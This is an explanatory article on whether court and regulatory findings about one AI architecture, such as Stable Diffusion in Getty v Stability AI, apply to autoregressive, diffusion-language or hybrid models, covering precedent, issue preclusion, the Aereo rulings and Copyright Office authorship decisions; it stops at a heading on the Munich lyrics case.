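# Can legal and regulatory findings about one AI architecture carry over to another?

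## What is an AI architecture, and what kinds of finding might carry over?

An AI model's architecture is the kind of neural network it uses and the procedure by which that network turns an input into an output. Architecture is separate from the model's training data and from how people use the model. For example, two image generators can share an architecture but have learned from quite different pictures, and two chatbots can give much the same answers even though they produce their sentences by different procedures.

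Courts, regulators and safety testers usually reach conclusions about one system at a time. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), for example, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court of Justice decided what remained of a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against the company behind Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Her judgment interprets a copyright statute, describes how Stable Diffusion works, and makes findings about the pictures it produces. Whether each of these applies to a chatbot, or to an image generator of another design, depends on how the systems differ and on what kind of conclusion the court reached.

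### How each kind of model produces an output

A neural network is a layered set of simple calculations whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called model weights. The weights start out random. During training, software repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures its error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Inference is the use of the network after training.

An autoregressive language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Suppose a user asks how a lawsuit ended and the model answers "The judge dismissed the copyright claim" (an invented example, with each word counted as one token). The network takes the question as input and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one, "The", and adds it to the text. The network then runs again on the question plus "The", which yields "judge", and so on: six tokens, six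 runs. *On Powerful Ways to Generate* (2025) reduces the procedure to a single function that appends a predicted token to a sequence, applied again and again to its own result. In terms of probability, the model splits the chance of a whole text into a product:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends only on the tokens to its left, so later words cannot change earlier ones. If the third draw had been "allowed", the rest of the answer would have had to follow from that word.

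Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which works on a picture as a whole. Its developers added random noise to training images and trained a network to remove it. To generate a picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each step, guided by the user's prompt, until a picture remains. The news site PPC Land lists three components: an autoencoder, which compresses and decompresses images; a text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers; and a U-Net, the network that removes the noise. The U-Net works on the compressed version of the image, which saves computing power. The randomness in the output comes mainly from the starting noise. According to the glossary of the High Court of Justice, if a user fixes the "seed" that determines this noise, the output will be identical or practically identical each time.

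Applying the same idea to text requires a substitute for noise, because a word cannot be slightly wrong the way a pixel can. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual substitute, masking, in which software replaces some of the tokens with blanks. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents LLaDA, a model that works this way. For each training text, the software picks a masking rate t at random between 0 and 1 and blanks out each token with probability t. The network predicts the missing tokens, and the training error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each correct token, divided by t to adjust for the number of blanks.

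To write an answer, LLaDA starts with nothing but blanks. On every pass the network predicts all the missing tokens at once. The software keeps the predictions in which the network has the most confidence, blanks out the others again, and runs the next pass with the kept words in place. With six tokens and three passes, two words survive each time:

| Pass | Autoregressive model | Diffusion language model |
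| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | (empty) | □ □ □ □ □ □ |
| 1 | The | The □ □ □ □ claim |
| 2 | The judge | The judge □ the □ claim |
| 3 | The judge dismissed | The judge dismissed the copyright claim |
| 4 | The judge dismissed the | (finished) |
| 5 | The judge dismissed the copyright | |
| 6 | The judge dismissed the copyright claim | |

In this run the network already had "claim" as context when it filled in "dismissed", which cannot happen in left-to-right writing. But it filled in "dismissed" and "copyright" in the same pass, so neither choice could depend on the other. Kuleshov and colleagues give "she sell", a blend of "she sells" and "they sell", as an example of the kind of error that results. In the plain version of the method, a word also cannot change once the software has kept it, but newer versions can blank it out again or overwrite it.

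Diffusion language models are still a minority, but companies sell and use them. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* reports that dozens of enterprises have put the company's previous model, Mercury 2, into production. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) announced Google's open-weight *DiffusionGemma* in June 2026. Kuleshov and colleagues write that nobody has yet scaled the method to the size, computing power and data of the leading autoregressive models.

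### Transformers and hybrids

The terms "transformer" and "diffusion model" describe different aspects of an AI model. A transformer is a network design in which each position in a sequence draws information from other positions. Autoregression and diffusion are methods of generation, and either can use a transformer. Machine-learning researchers often use "architecture" to mean only the network, and in that sense Kuleshov and colleagues write that diffusion is not an architecture. A wider sense of the word, covering both the network and the method of generation, suits legal questions because a ruling may depend on either.

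Experiments show the separation clearly. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares two transformers, one trained with each method, using the same data, hardware and computing budget. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) likewise holds the network and data fixed and varies only the order in which the model breaks up the text. LLaDA is close to an ordinary language-model transformer without the causal mask, which hides later tokens from earlier positions.

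Image generators also differ in how they work, so a lawyer who knows only that a product makes images knows rather little about its method. In *UGen*, Tang, Liu and Xiao (2025) converted images into token sequences and had a single transformer generate both text and images autoregressively. The image generator in *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion* (2026) uses diffusion, but one transformer encodes, denoises and decodes, while Stable Diffusion has separate parts for these steps.

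Many recent systems combine the two methods. In *Transfusion* (2024), one transformer writes text token by token until it produces a marker for the start of an image. The software then switches to diffusion, completes the picture, adds a closing marker and goes back to writing text. The survey *Multi-modal Generative AI* (2024) also covers a looser arrangement, which connects a language model to a separately trained diffusion model. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026) uses both methods for text. The model drafts several tokens by diffusion, then checks them autoregressively with the same weights.

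DiffusionGemma is a hybrid in two ways. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how the model refines a block of 256 tokens, freezes it, and moves on to the next, so the text grows left to right one block at a time. Each block starts as random tokens rather than blanks, and any token can change until the block is complete. In the report's two-word example, "blue moon" becomes "dark cloud" and then "red sunset". A block takes about twelve passes on average.

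The other way concerns its origin. Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma by further training Gemma 4, an autoregressive model, using less than a tenth of the original's token budget. Such conversions are common. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists seven other models or model lines whose makers adapted autoregressive models and largely kept the weights. DiffusionGemma's finished weights can still be loaded into the Gemma 4 design to write one token at a time, and the scores then fall between those of its diffusion mode and Gemma 4. This makes it hard to treat the two architectures as separate classes. The weights contain the same things in both modes, but a statement about the order in which the words appear may be true in one mode and false in the other.

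### Search tools and agents

Some AI products retrieve existing text instead of generating new text. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that the legal publisher Thomson Reuters sued for copyright infringement in the United States, offered a search engine for lawyers. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, users entered a legal question and received quotations from judicial opinions. Such a tool scores the passages in a collection for relevance and displays the best matches. It can show only sentences already in the collection, whereas a generative model draws from a probability distribution and can produce sentences that nobody has written. If a company has a language model compose an answer from the search results, the combined product is generative.

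An agent is a model that software runs in a loop, with tools, memory and permission to act. The model might output a request to open a web page. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, until the task is finished or something stops the loop. None of this requires a particular method of generation. *LLaDA-VLA* (2025) builds a vision-language-action model, the kind that controls robots, on a diffusion language model. Kuleshov and colleagues reproduce a chart from Inception in which a diffusion model runs several times faster than autoregressive models of similar quality on an index of agent tasks. "Agent" therefore describes how a model is deployed, so it doesn't belong in a list with "autoregressive model" and "diffusion model". A product can differ in architecture, deployment or both from the one a court examined.

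### Four kinds of finding

A rule of law states what a legal text or doctrine requires. The British statute in the Getty case restricts dealings in an "article" that is an "infringing copy", and Stability AI argued that an article must be a tangible thing. The judge held that an electronic copy in intangible storage can qualify, and her reasoning on that point does not depend on the model's use of diffusion.

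A fact about mechanism, such as "the weights store no images", describes how a system works. The judge in the High Court's Stable Diffusion case called the weights "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt", in a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory. A measured behaviour records what a system did under stated conditions, such as a hypothetical finding that "it refused 95% of requests". That number applies to one version of one model, with one set of prompts and settings. A shared method of generation is not enough to make such findings transferable. After the High Court of Justice made factual findings that ruled out trade mark infringement for Stable Diffusion XL and 1.6, it still had to examine versions 1.x and 2.x, although all of them turn noise into pictures.

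Findings about mechanism and behaviour can also seem to conflict. Orrick's *Pixels at Dawn* (2025), a law firm's note on the case, reports that the experts agreed Stable Diffusion can produce images that derive wholly or partly from a training image, potentially because of memorisation, where a model retains particular training items well enough to reproduce them closely. The judge could therefore find that the weights store no pictures even though the model may sometimes produce a near copy. Citing the case for only one of these points leaves out relevant evidence.

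The last kind of finding is a regulatory classification, which places a system in a category that carries legal duties. The EU AI Act's category of "general-purpose AI model" covers models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A diffusion language model that can translate, summarise and write code seems to fit that description just as well as an autoregressive model does.

Well-known conclusions often combine a rule with a fact about mechanism, and they fail if either part fails. "Stable Diffusion is not an infringing copy" rests on the rule that an infringing copy has to be a copy, and on the fact that the model's weights are not a copy and do not contain one. The rule is open to challenge, as Tobitt (2025) reported in Press Gazette that Getty Images had received permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". Someone with a different model could also dispute whether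 the fact holds for that model.

### Binding, persuading and counting as evidence

A finding can carry over in three senses. The first is that it binds, meaning a later court has to follow it. Only the holding of a judgment can do this, not remarks made in passing. A finding that one company's weights store no images does not bind a court hearing a claim against another company about another model.

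A court may also give weight to a ruling it is free to disregard because it finds the reasoning persuasive. Mrs Justice Smith did this with a decision of the EU's Court of Justice, which had held, in a case about a different legal provision, that saving a work to cloud storage reproduces it. She wrote that the decision "fortified" a view she had already reached on other grounds.

Lastly, a finding may carry over as evidence, by making a claim about another system more or less probable. Most safety evaluations can carry over only in this way, since one tester's result doesn't oblige another tester to agree. A test of Gemma 4 is presumably some evidence about DiffusionGemma, which started from Gemma 4's weights. The strength of that evidence depends on what the test measured.

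### The working test

Each of these cases can be tested by finding the premise that the conclusion rests on and checking whether it is true of the other system. The Getty judgment contains an example of each outcome. When Parliament passed the copyright statute in 1988, electronic storage meant objects such as floppy disks, but the statute refers to storing a work in "any medium". The premise is that someone has stored a copy electronically. This is also true of cloud storage, so Mrs Justice Smith applied the statute to it as part of the "same genus of facts". Stability AI cited a case in which a judge had said that importation happens when goods physically arrive in the country. Mrs Justice Smith replied that the remark concerned a shipment of shoes. Its premise was a physical cargo, so it had no bearing on the import of software.

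The same steps apply to facts and measurements. The finding "the weights store no images" does not refer to noise or U-Nets, so it could still hold for a model that generates images differently, provided that model's weights hold no copies. The invented 95% refusal rate may depend on something that does change with the method of generation. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) point out in *A2D* that the usual refusal training assumes a fixed order of writing, which diffusion language models do not have.

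Judges and testers do not always state the premise, and sometimes nobody has examined it. Getty Images never alleged that Stable Diffusion stores copies of its photographs. The judge wrote that she could decide only the issues left in the case, on the evidence and arguments the parties had put forward. Her statement about storage is therefore weaker evidence about other models than it would be if the parties had disputed it.

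## When does a ruling on one technology govern a case about another?

A judge must first determine whether the law requires her to follow an earlier ruling, and which statements in it are binding. Only then can she check whether the ruling's premise holds for a new system. Courts settled the rules for this first step long before image generators existed. Under those rules, a conclusion of law can apply to far more later cases than a finding of fact can.

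### Holdings and passing remarks

In common-law countries such as the United States and England, a court must follow the holdings of the courts above it. A holding is the rule the earlier court needed to decide its case. Anything else in the judgment is dictum, which later judges may adopt or ignore.

Lawyers often disagree about whether a statement in a ruling is a holding or dictum. In *Alfred Bell v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), the federal appeals court in New York held that engravers could own copyright in their prints of old paintings because the prints differed enough from the originals. The judges added that an engraver startled by a clap of thunder could adopt the accidental result as his own. Jason Allen, who is suing over the refusal to register a picture he made with the image generator Midjourney, relies on that remark to argue that he can adopt what the software gave him. The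 U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) answers that the remark is dictum and concerns only an artist's own slips. Yet a year earlier, the Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), a study of who owns AI output, had introduced the engraver's right to adopt an accident with the words "the court held".

Even a clear holding binds only the courts below. Allen's case is in the federal trial court in Colorado, which answers to the Tenth Circuit, so no ruling from New York can bind it. Neither can *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), in which the appeals court in Washington held that a copyrightable work needs a human author. The Supreme Court declined in March 2026 to hear an appeal, which leaves that ruling in place but doesn't make it a national precedent. *Thaler* wouldn't decide Allen's case even if it were binding.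 Stephen Thaler had told the Copyright Office that his machine made its picture autonomously, so the judges didn't have to consider how much prompting makes a person an author.

Trial court decisions carry even less weight. The trial judge's ruling in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* does not bind other judges. In England, a High Court judge may depart from another High Court judge's decision, such as the Getty judgment, but seldom does so without a strong reason.

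### Courts in Germany and the EU

German courts start from the statute, and the constitution makes judges independent and subject only to the law. A lower court may therefore usually disagree with the Federal Court of Justice, the highest civil court. In practice lower courts mostly follow it, since a judge who departs from settled case law can expect to be reversed. But the Federal Constitutional Court's decisions bind all courts and authorities, and a lower court must apply the higher court's legal view when a case is sent back to it. A regional court's ruling against one AI company can persuade other regional courts but does not bind them.

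National courts in the EU send the Court of Justice questions about the meaning of EU law, and its answers bind the court that asked and carry authority throughout the Union. The national court normally finds the facts and applies the answer to them. The Court's reading of a directive therefore carries over to cases in other member states, but the description of the machine in the original case does not. In *CILFIT* (1982), the Court also accepted that a national court of last resort need not ask again when earlier decisions have dealt with the point of law, even if the questions are not strictly identical.

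### When a finding of fact binds

For findings of fact, American courts require the identity that the EU court did not. The doctrine is issue preclusion, also called collateral estoppel, and the leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Parklane Hosiery Co. v. Shore* (1979). A shareholder had brought a class action against Parklane over a misleading statement about a merger. Before that case came to trial, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, sued over the same statement and won after a four-day trial. The Supreme Court held that Parklane could not dispute again whether the statement was misleading, even though the shareholders had taken no part in the regulator's case. The shareholders still had to prove their injury and damages, because no court had yet decided those questions.

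Preclusion requires an identical issue that the parties actually litigated and that was necessary to the first judgment. These requirements are strict because preclusion takes away a party's right to argue a point, on the ground that the party has already argued that same point and lost.

Suppose a court finds that a company copied a photo archive to train its image generator, and that the generator can reproduce one photograph of a lighthouse. Whether either finding binds in a later case would depend on the issue and the parties, not on how similar the architectures are. Other photographers whose work is in the archive could try to hold the company to the first finding, even if it has since moved to another architecture, because what it copied hasn't changed. They could not use the second finding, because whether the generator can reproduce a different picture is a different issue. A rival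 company could contest both findings, even if its own generator had the same design, because due process forbids a court from binding someone who never had a chance to be heard.

A trial judge may also refuse preclusion where it would be unfair. The Supreme Court said this could happen when the first claim was too small to be worth fighting, or when procedures in the second court could change the result. It also cited a professor's example of a railway collision in which 50 passengers sue separately. The railway wins 25 cases and loses the next, and the professor argues that the remaining 24 passengers should not win automatically. An AI developer that has already faced several similar lawsuits could make the same objection.

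### Facts that courts borrow anyway

Preclusion deals mainly with what Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, called adjudicative facts. These are facts about the parties, such as who did what and when. In a 1942 article, Davis distinguished them from legislative facts, the general facts a judge uses to work out what the law should be. For example, "This company's model holds no copy of this photograph" is an adjudicative fact. "Image generators learn patterns and do not store pictures" becomes a legislative fact if a judge relies on it to decide what "copy" should mean.

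Courts check legislative facts much less carefully than adjudicative facts. The federal rule on judicial notice, which limits what a judge may accept without proof, covers only adjudicative facts. A judge can take a general description of a technology from a brief, an article or an earlier opinion, even if no one has cross-examined its author.

In *Factual Precedents* (2013), law professor Allison Orr Larsen followed such claims into later cases and found that lower courts cite Supreme Court opinions as authority for general statements about the world, much as they cite them for law. She argues that these statements should have no force as precedent, because facts change and the Justices often draw on untested sources. Her objection seems especially strong for AI. An appeals court could describe "generative AI" from a record about one 2022 product, and a trial judge could quote that description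 years later in a case about a product that works differently. The doctrine of precedent wouldn't require the trial judge to repeat the mistake, but the judge might do so because quoting a higher court is easier than hearing experts.

### Two rulings on television

How widely a legal rule applies depends partly on how much engineering detail the court includes in it. Two American cases about television differed on this point.

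In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the appeals court in New York considered a remote video recording service. Customers of the cable company Cablevision pressed "record" at home, and the company's central servers saved the programme. If a thousand customers recorded the same film, the servers kept a thousand copies, and each customer could play only their own. Television and film companies sued for copyright infringement.

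The court found that the system's buffer held each fragment of the incoming programmes for at most 1.2 seconds, which was too brief to count as a copy under the statute. It held that the customer made the lasting copy, because the customer gave the command. It also held that playing a film from one person's copy to that person's home was not a performance "to the public". Cablevision won because of its system's design, and a single shared copy of the film would have raised a different question. The judges warned that separate copies would not protect every delivery service from liability.

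Aereo, a start-up, then built a service around that ruling. It filled a warehouse with thousands of dime-sized antennas. When a subscriber chose a broadcast programme, the system assigned them an antenna, made a personal copy and streamed it over the internet a few seconds behind the broadcast. The appeals court followed *Cartoon Network* and ruled for Aereo. Judge Denny Chin dissented, calling the system a "Rube Goldberg-like contrivance".

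In *ABC v. Aereo* (2014), the Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the majority, noted that early cable companies had picked up broadcasts with a shared antenna and sent them to homes, and that Congress rewrote the statute in 1976 to bring them under copyright. He reasoned that Aereo did much the same for its viewers. Its individual antennas and copies were out of subscribers' sight and made no difference to what they received. The Court did not decide how the law applied to cloud storage and remote recorders.

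In dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia called this "guilt by resemblance". In his view, Aereo supplied equipment and the subscriber chose the programme and started the machine, so Aereo performed nothing. He also complained that the majority gave no test for how closely a service must resemble cable. That complaint soon looked fair. Aereo asked for the compulsory licence that the Copyright Act gives to cable systems, and in October 2014 a trial judge refused because resembling a cable company under one section of the Act did not make Aereo a cable system under another.

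AI developers face the same two kinds of rule. If a court finds a developer not liable because of where its generator stores data, other developers can copy that arrangement, and plaintiffs can sue over any product that departs from it. If the court looks at what users receive, switching from diffusion to autoregression makes no difference, but developers then have to guess which similarities a court will consider important.

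### Arguments about technology-neutral law

Breyer's approach rests on the long-standing principle that law should regulate what people do and leave the choice of tool open. A statute written this way needs fewer amendments as technology changes. It also gives companies less reason to build wasteful systems, such as a warehouse of tiny antennas, just to change how the law treats them.

Bert-Jaap Koops, a Dutch scholar of technology regulation, pointed out in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006) that the slogan "technology neutrality" covers several aims, which can conflict. For example, broad wording lasts longer but makes it less clear what people may do today. Chris Reed's *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (2007) distinguishes three kinds of neutrality. A technology-indifferent law, such as a ban on forging signatures, applies in the same way whatever tool is used.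 An implementation-neutral law targets one technology but does not favour any way of building it. A potentially neutral law does favour some designs, but makers of the others could adapt their products to comply. A rule that every image generator must record its starting noise would be potentially neutral at best, since an autoregressive generator has no starting noise and its makers would have to record its random draws instead.

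Brad Greenberg is more sceptical in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016), arguing that neutral words in a copyright statute do not remove the difficulty of applying it to unforeseen machines. Judges still have to decide whether words written with older machines in mind cover the new one, often with little guidance from the legislature. *Aereo* fits this criticism well because both sides applied the same neutral verb, "perform", but disagreed about who was performing.

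A ruling under a neutrally worded rule can also depend on the technology, because a court or agency may rely on a technical fact to apply the rule. The US Copyright Office relied on such a fact in its first detailed decision on an AI image generator.

### Noise and authorship in "Zarya of the Dawn"

Kris Kashtanova wrote the text of the comic book "Zarya of the Dawn" and made its pictures with Midjourney. The Copyright Office registered the comic, then learned how Kashtanova had made the pictures. In a letter of 21 February 2023, it replaced the registration with a narrower one. According to the law firm Manatt's *A New Dawn for Copyright?*, the new registration covered the text and the selection and arrangement of text and pictures, but not the pictures themselves.

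The legal rule came from *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), in which the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a studio portrait of Oscar Wilde. The photographer counted as the author because he had posed the sitter, arranged the costume and set the light. The Copyright Office asked whether Kashtanova had likewise formed the images, and concluded that a person who types prompts into Midjourney does not. Its technical reason, quoted in Creative Commons' *Zarya of the Dawn* (2023), was that Midjourney starts from "a field of visual 'noise'" and refines it using tokens made from the prompt. The Office also wrote that users cannot predict what Midjourney will create. IPWatchdog's *Recognizing AI-Assisted Art* (2023) criticizes that passage for applying the wrong legal standard.

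Managing IP's *Why there's hope for AI users after Midjourney ruling* immediately suggested that the decision might have limited application because it rested on how Midjourney operates. Whether its application is limited depends on which of the letter's reasons was essential to the decision. The letter contains a claim about mechanism (the picture starts as noise), a claim about behaviour (nobody can predict the picture) and a conclusion about control (the user does not decide what the picture looks like).

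The first claim is false for an autoregressive image generator, which does not start from a field of noise. The second claim still holds in ordinary use, because the software normally samples each token at random, so two runs on the same prompt produce different pictures.

Users can remove much of the randomness in either design. A Midjourney user can fix the seed and get nearly identical images from the same prompt, and a developer can set an autoregressive model to output the most probable token every time. If unpredictability were the real reason for refusal, fixing the seed ought to make someone an author, which would be odd because being able to repeat a result doesn't prove that the person designed it.

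The U.S. Copyright Office's January 2025 report made authorship depend on how much control the user had, whether or not the user could foresee the result. Its staff asked Google's Gemini for a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe, in a long prompt full of photographic terms. The picture had the cat and the pipe but lacked the detailed wood that the prompt requested. The system chose the cat's breed, pose and facial expression, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. None of these gaps between prompt and picture depends on noise, so the same reasoning would apply to any system that makes most of the visible choices itself.

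The Office had already applied the idea to text. Its registration guidance of March 2023 gave the example of a request for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, where the technology determines the rhymes and the words of each line. The familiar chatbots then were autoregressive. In the 2025 report, the Office declined to sort works by type of system. Scenario, a company that commented on the study, had proposed a presumption in favour of copyright for output from "multimodal" generators and against it for output from "unimodal" ones. The Office replied that whether a system assists human creativity or stands in for it depends on how people use it. The refusal of authorship for a single prompt therefore carries over to autoregressive generators as persuasive reasoning, but the sentence about noise does not.

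### What iterative editing changes

The report concludes that prompts alone do not give users enough control under "current generally available technology", and the Office wrote that it might decide otherwise if users gained more control. It rejected repeated prompting because each new attempt rolls the dice again. That is a premise about how the tool works, and it can be false for editing tools.

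Midjourney lets a user mark part of a picture and regenerate only that region with a new prompt, turning a path through a meadow into a stream while the rest stays the same. The Copyright Office accepted that such tools can let users control the selection and placement of individual elements, and that the result should be copyrightable where the changes are original enough. The *Zarya* letter concerned the same company and the same general method of starting from noise. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Office Report on Authorship & AI (PDF)* (2025) welcomed the clarification but disputed that selecting and editing can be separated from iterative prompting. The criticism has some force, since an artist who rewrites a prompt after seeing a result is also reacting to the image.

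Newer generators take plain-English instructions such as "make the coat red" and apply them to the existing picture. OpenAI says that one of the best known, which it added to ChatGPT in March 2025, is autoregressive. In the Allen case, the Office's lawyers set such models aside in a footnote. They wrote that nothing in the record showed Allen's first 623 prompts affecting how Midjourney handled the 624th, and that he could only accept or reject a whole image. The footnote distinguishes the models by their ability to edit and does not mention autoregression. That seems the right distinction, since a diffusion model can edit too.

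The footnote's account of Allen's options is a little too simple, though. Elsewhere in the same brief, the lawyers describe Midjourney's "variations" feature, which Allen used to turn a picture he liked into four more with a similar style and composition. So he could carry something from one round to the next, if only by choosing which picture to vary.

A system that remembers earlier rounds would not automatically make its user an author either. The Office mainly compares the user to a client who commissions a human artist, and human artists also remember instructions. In *Geshwind v. Garrick* (1990), a producer who had asked an animator to change details was not the author of the animation. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), a man who gave a printer exact directions for combining a set of maps could be an author, because the printer only had to carry them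 out. An instruction to redden a coat lies somewhere between these cases, because the user picks the colour but the model determines the shade, the folds and the way the light falls. Depending on the edits, a user who has made fifty of them may have determined much of the picture or may only have approved what the model produced.

The Office has done something like this with drawings. It registered "Rose Enigma", another work by Kashtanova, who had fed a hand-drawn mask and flowers into a generator. The drawn lines remained visible in the output. It refused to register "Suryast", a photograph that software had redone in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, because the original photograph was not clearly enough visible in the result. In both cases the Office compared the human contribution with the finished picture, which an examiner can do for any architecture.

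### The state of *Allen v. Perlmutter*

Allen's picture, "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", won a prize at a Colorado state fair in 2022. He made it by entering at least 624 prompts in Midjourney, choosing one result, retouching it in Photoshop and enlarging it. The Copyright Office offered to consider registering his own changes if he disclaimed the Midjourney image. He declined, and sued in September 2024. In August 2025 he asked for summary judgment, which is a decision without a trial, and the Office did the same on 16 January 2026. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* lists William J. Martinez as the judge. The Artificial Inventor Project's case tracker, *Allen v Perlmutter*, listed no ruling at the end of August 2026.

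Noise came up again in this dispute when the Office's final refusal attributed most of the picture's expression to "outside forces", including Midjourney's training data and the initial noise. But the Office's lawyers now say that randomness does not in itself bar registration and only illustrates how much of the picture came from Midjourney. On that view, noise is evidence that the user lacked control, and other evidence could show the same thing.

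Some of the evidence comes from the *Zarya* file, including four pictures that Midjourney made when asked for a happy white bunny with low ears. Several of the bunnies have high ears, and one is missing an ear. Allen refused to disclose his own prompts, so the lawyers use these pictures to show how loosely Midjourney followed prompts. The inference is reasonable because both cases involve the same product at about the same time, although it can't show what Allen's prompts did. The pictures would be poor evidence about a different company's generator, or about a model that corrects the ears when asked.

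The standard of review will limit what a ruling can establish. Judge Martinez must decide for himself what the Copyright Act means by authorship, and other courts may find his interpretation persuasive in cases about other technologies. On the facts, he may consider only the record the Office had, and he must accept the Office's findings if a reasonable person could have reached them. A victory for the Office would therefore mean that it had enough evidence about Midjourney as Allen used it in 2022. An artist who works with an editing model could bring a different record, including every instruction and every intermediate picture.

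## Do a model's weights contain the works and personal data it was trained on?

A file of model weights is a long list of numbers. Nobody can open it and find a photograph or search it for a name, yet some models can reproduce text from their training data almost word for word. In November 2025, two European courts gave seemingly contradictory answers to whether a model's weights contain the works it was trained on. On 4 November, the High Court in London found that the weights of Stable Diffusion store no copies of Getty Images' photographs. A week later, the Munich Regional Court found that OpenAI's language models contain the lyrics of nine German songs.

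The way each court reached its finding suggests that the results differ for reasons other than architecture. Someone who knew only the results could attribute the difference to architecture, because Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model and OpenAI's models are autoregressive. A company with a diffusion language model would like that explanation, because it would bring its product under the London court's finding.

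### What the London court decided

At first, Getty Images also accused Stability AI of copying photographs to train Stable Diffusion and of letting the model reproduce some of them. SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* says Getty dropped the training claim because that claim lacked a link to the UK, and dropped the output claim after Stability AI blocked the prompts behind it. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith later dismissed these claims in an order and, the law firm CMS reports, noted that Getty had pursued them until closing submissions. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* says she required the order to state that the court had not adjudicated on primary infringement.

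The remaining claim was for secondary infringement, which concerns dealing in infringing copies rather than making them. Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI* sets out the provisions. Section 22 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 forbids importing an "article" that the importer knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". Section 23 covers possessing or dealing in one. Under section 27(3), an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. A pirated book printed abroad is the obvious example.

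Getty argued that Stability AI had copied its photographs during training, and that the same training in the UK would have infringed copyright. Because training produced the weights, Getty argued, they were an infringing copy under section 27(3), whatever they contained. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty did not claim the model was a copy of its photographs or stored any of them.

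The judge accepted much of this. According to Paul Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, she found evidence that the training had used Getty's pictures, probably in the United States. She treated downloads of the weights in the UK as importation, and she thought Stability AI would have had reason to know the model was an infringing copy, had it been one. But she rejected Getty's conclusion. She held that copying during the making of a model is not enough, because in the end "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted by the law firm Wiggin, 2025).

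Adde (2026) notes a further finding in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, that the weights had never contained a copy. This matters because an English judge in *Sony v Ball* (2004) treated a games console's memory chip as an infringing copy while it briefly held a game's code. If Stable Diffusion's weights had held a photograph early in training and then lost it, Getty could have tried a similar argument.

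The technical evidence was thinner than the judge's firm wording suggests. Taylor Wessing's *AI and copyright litigation in the EU and the UK* reports two points from it: the weights do not directly store the pixel values of the training images, and no evidence showed that the model had memorised a copyrighted work. The first point doesn't establish that the weights contain no copies. A JPEG file doesn't directly store pixel values either, only coefficients from which software calculates them, yet everyone accepts that a JPEG of a photograph is a copy. The lack of evidence of memorisation is more useful, but by the end of the trial Getty had no claim left that depended on proving memorisation.

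Getty took the meaning of "infringing copy" to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Tobitt says Getty argues that nobody need have made an actual copy. When Mrs Justice Smith granted permission to appeal, she wrote that the point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". If Getty wins, the contents of the weights will no longer matter for this kind of claim. Training an autoregressive model also involves copying works, so the new rule would apply equally to imported chatbots and imported image generators. If Getty loses, the High Court will have to follow the rule that an infringing copy must be a copy, and claimants will have to prove what each model contains. The appeal will not settle whether training in the UK infringes copyright, because Getty abandoned that claim.

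### Why a size comparison cannot rule out a few copies

The London evidence included a comparison of sizes. The training images took up about 220 terabytes and the weights 3.44 gigabytes:

220,000 GB ÷ 3.44 GB ≈ 64,000

This is strong evidence that the model is not a compressed archive of all its training data. If the average picture took up 100 kilobytes, 220 terabytes would hold 2.2 billion pictures, and the weights would have about 1.6 bytes for each. No compression method can fit a recognisable photograph into 1.6 bytes, which is less than two letters of plain text take up.

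But copyright protects individual works, and an average is very weak evidence about any one of them. If the model stored 1,000 of these pictures in full, they would take up 100 megabytes, or about 3% of the weights. The space left for each of the other pictures would fall from 1.56 bytes to 1.52. Someone who knew only the average could not tell this model from one that stored no pictures.

The ratio does limit how many training pictures the weights could hold. At most one in 64,000 could fit if stored at full size, and fewer in practice because the weights are also needed to generate new images. For an agency with a million pictures in the training data, that is about 16 pictures. If a network can keep a recognisable version of a picture in a twentieth of the space, the limit rises to one in 3,200, or about 310 of the agency's pictures.

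Repetition makes the average even less informative. A picture that appears 1,000 times in the training data adds 100 megabytes to the 220 terabytes, but the model would only have to store it once, and every appearance pushes the weights in roughly the same direction. Getty's watermark appeared on a great many photographs, and some versions of Stable Diffusion learned it well enough to draw it on new pictures, which is why Getty had a trade mark claim. This shows that a model that learned patterns can also reproduce something specific from its training data. It doesn't prove that any photograph survived in the weights, because a watermark is much simpler than a photograph.

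### Nine song lyrics in Munich

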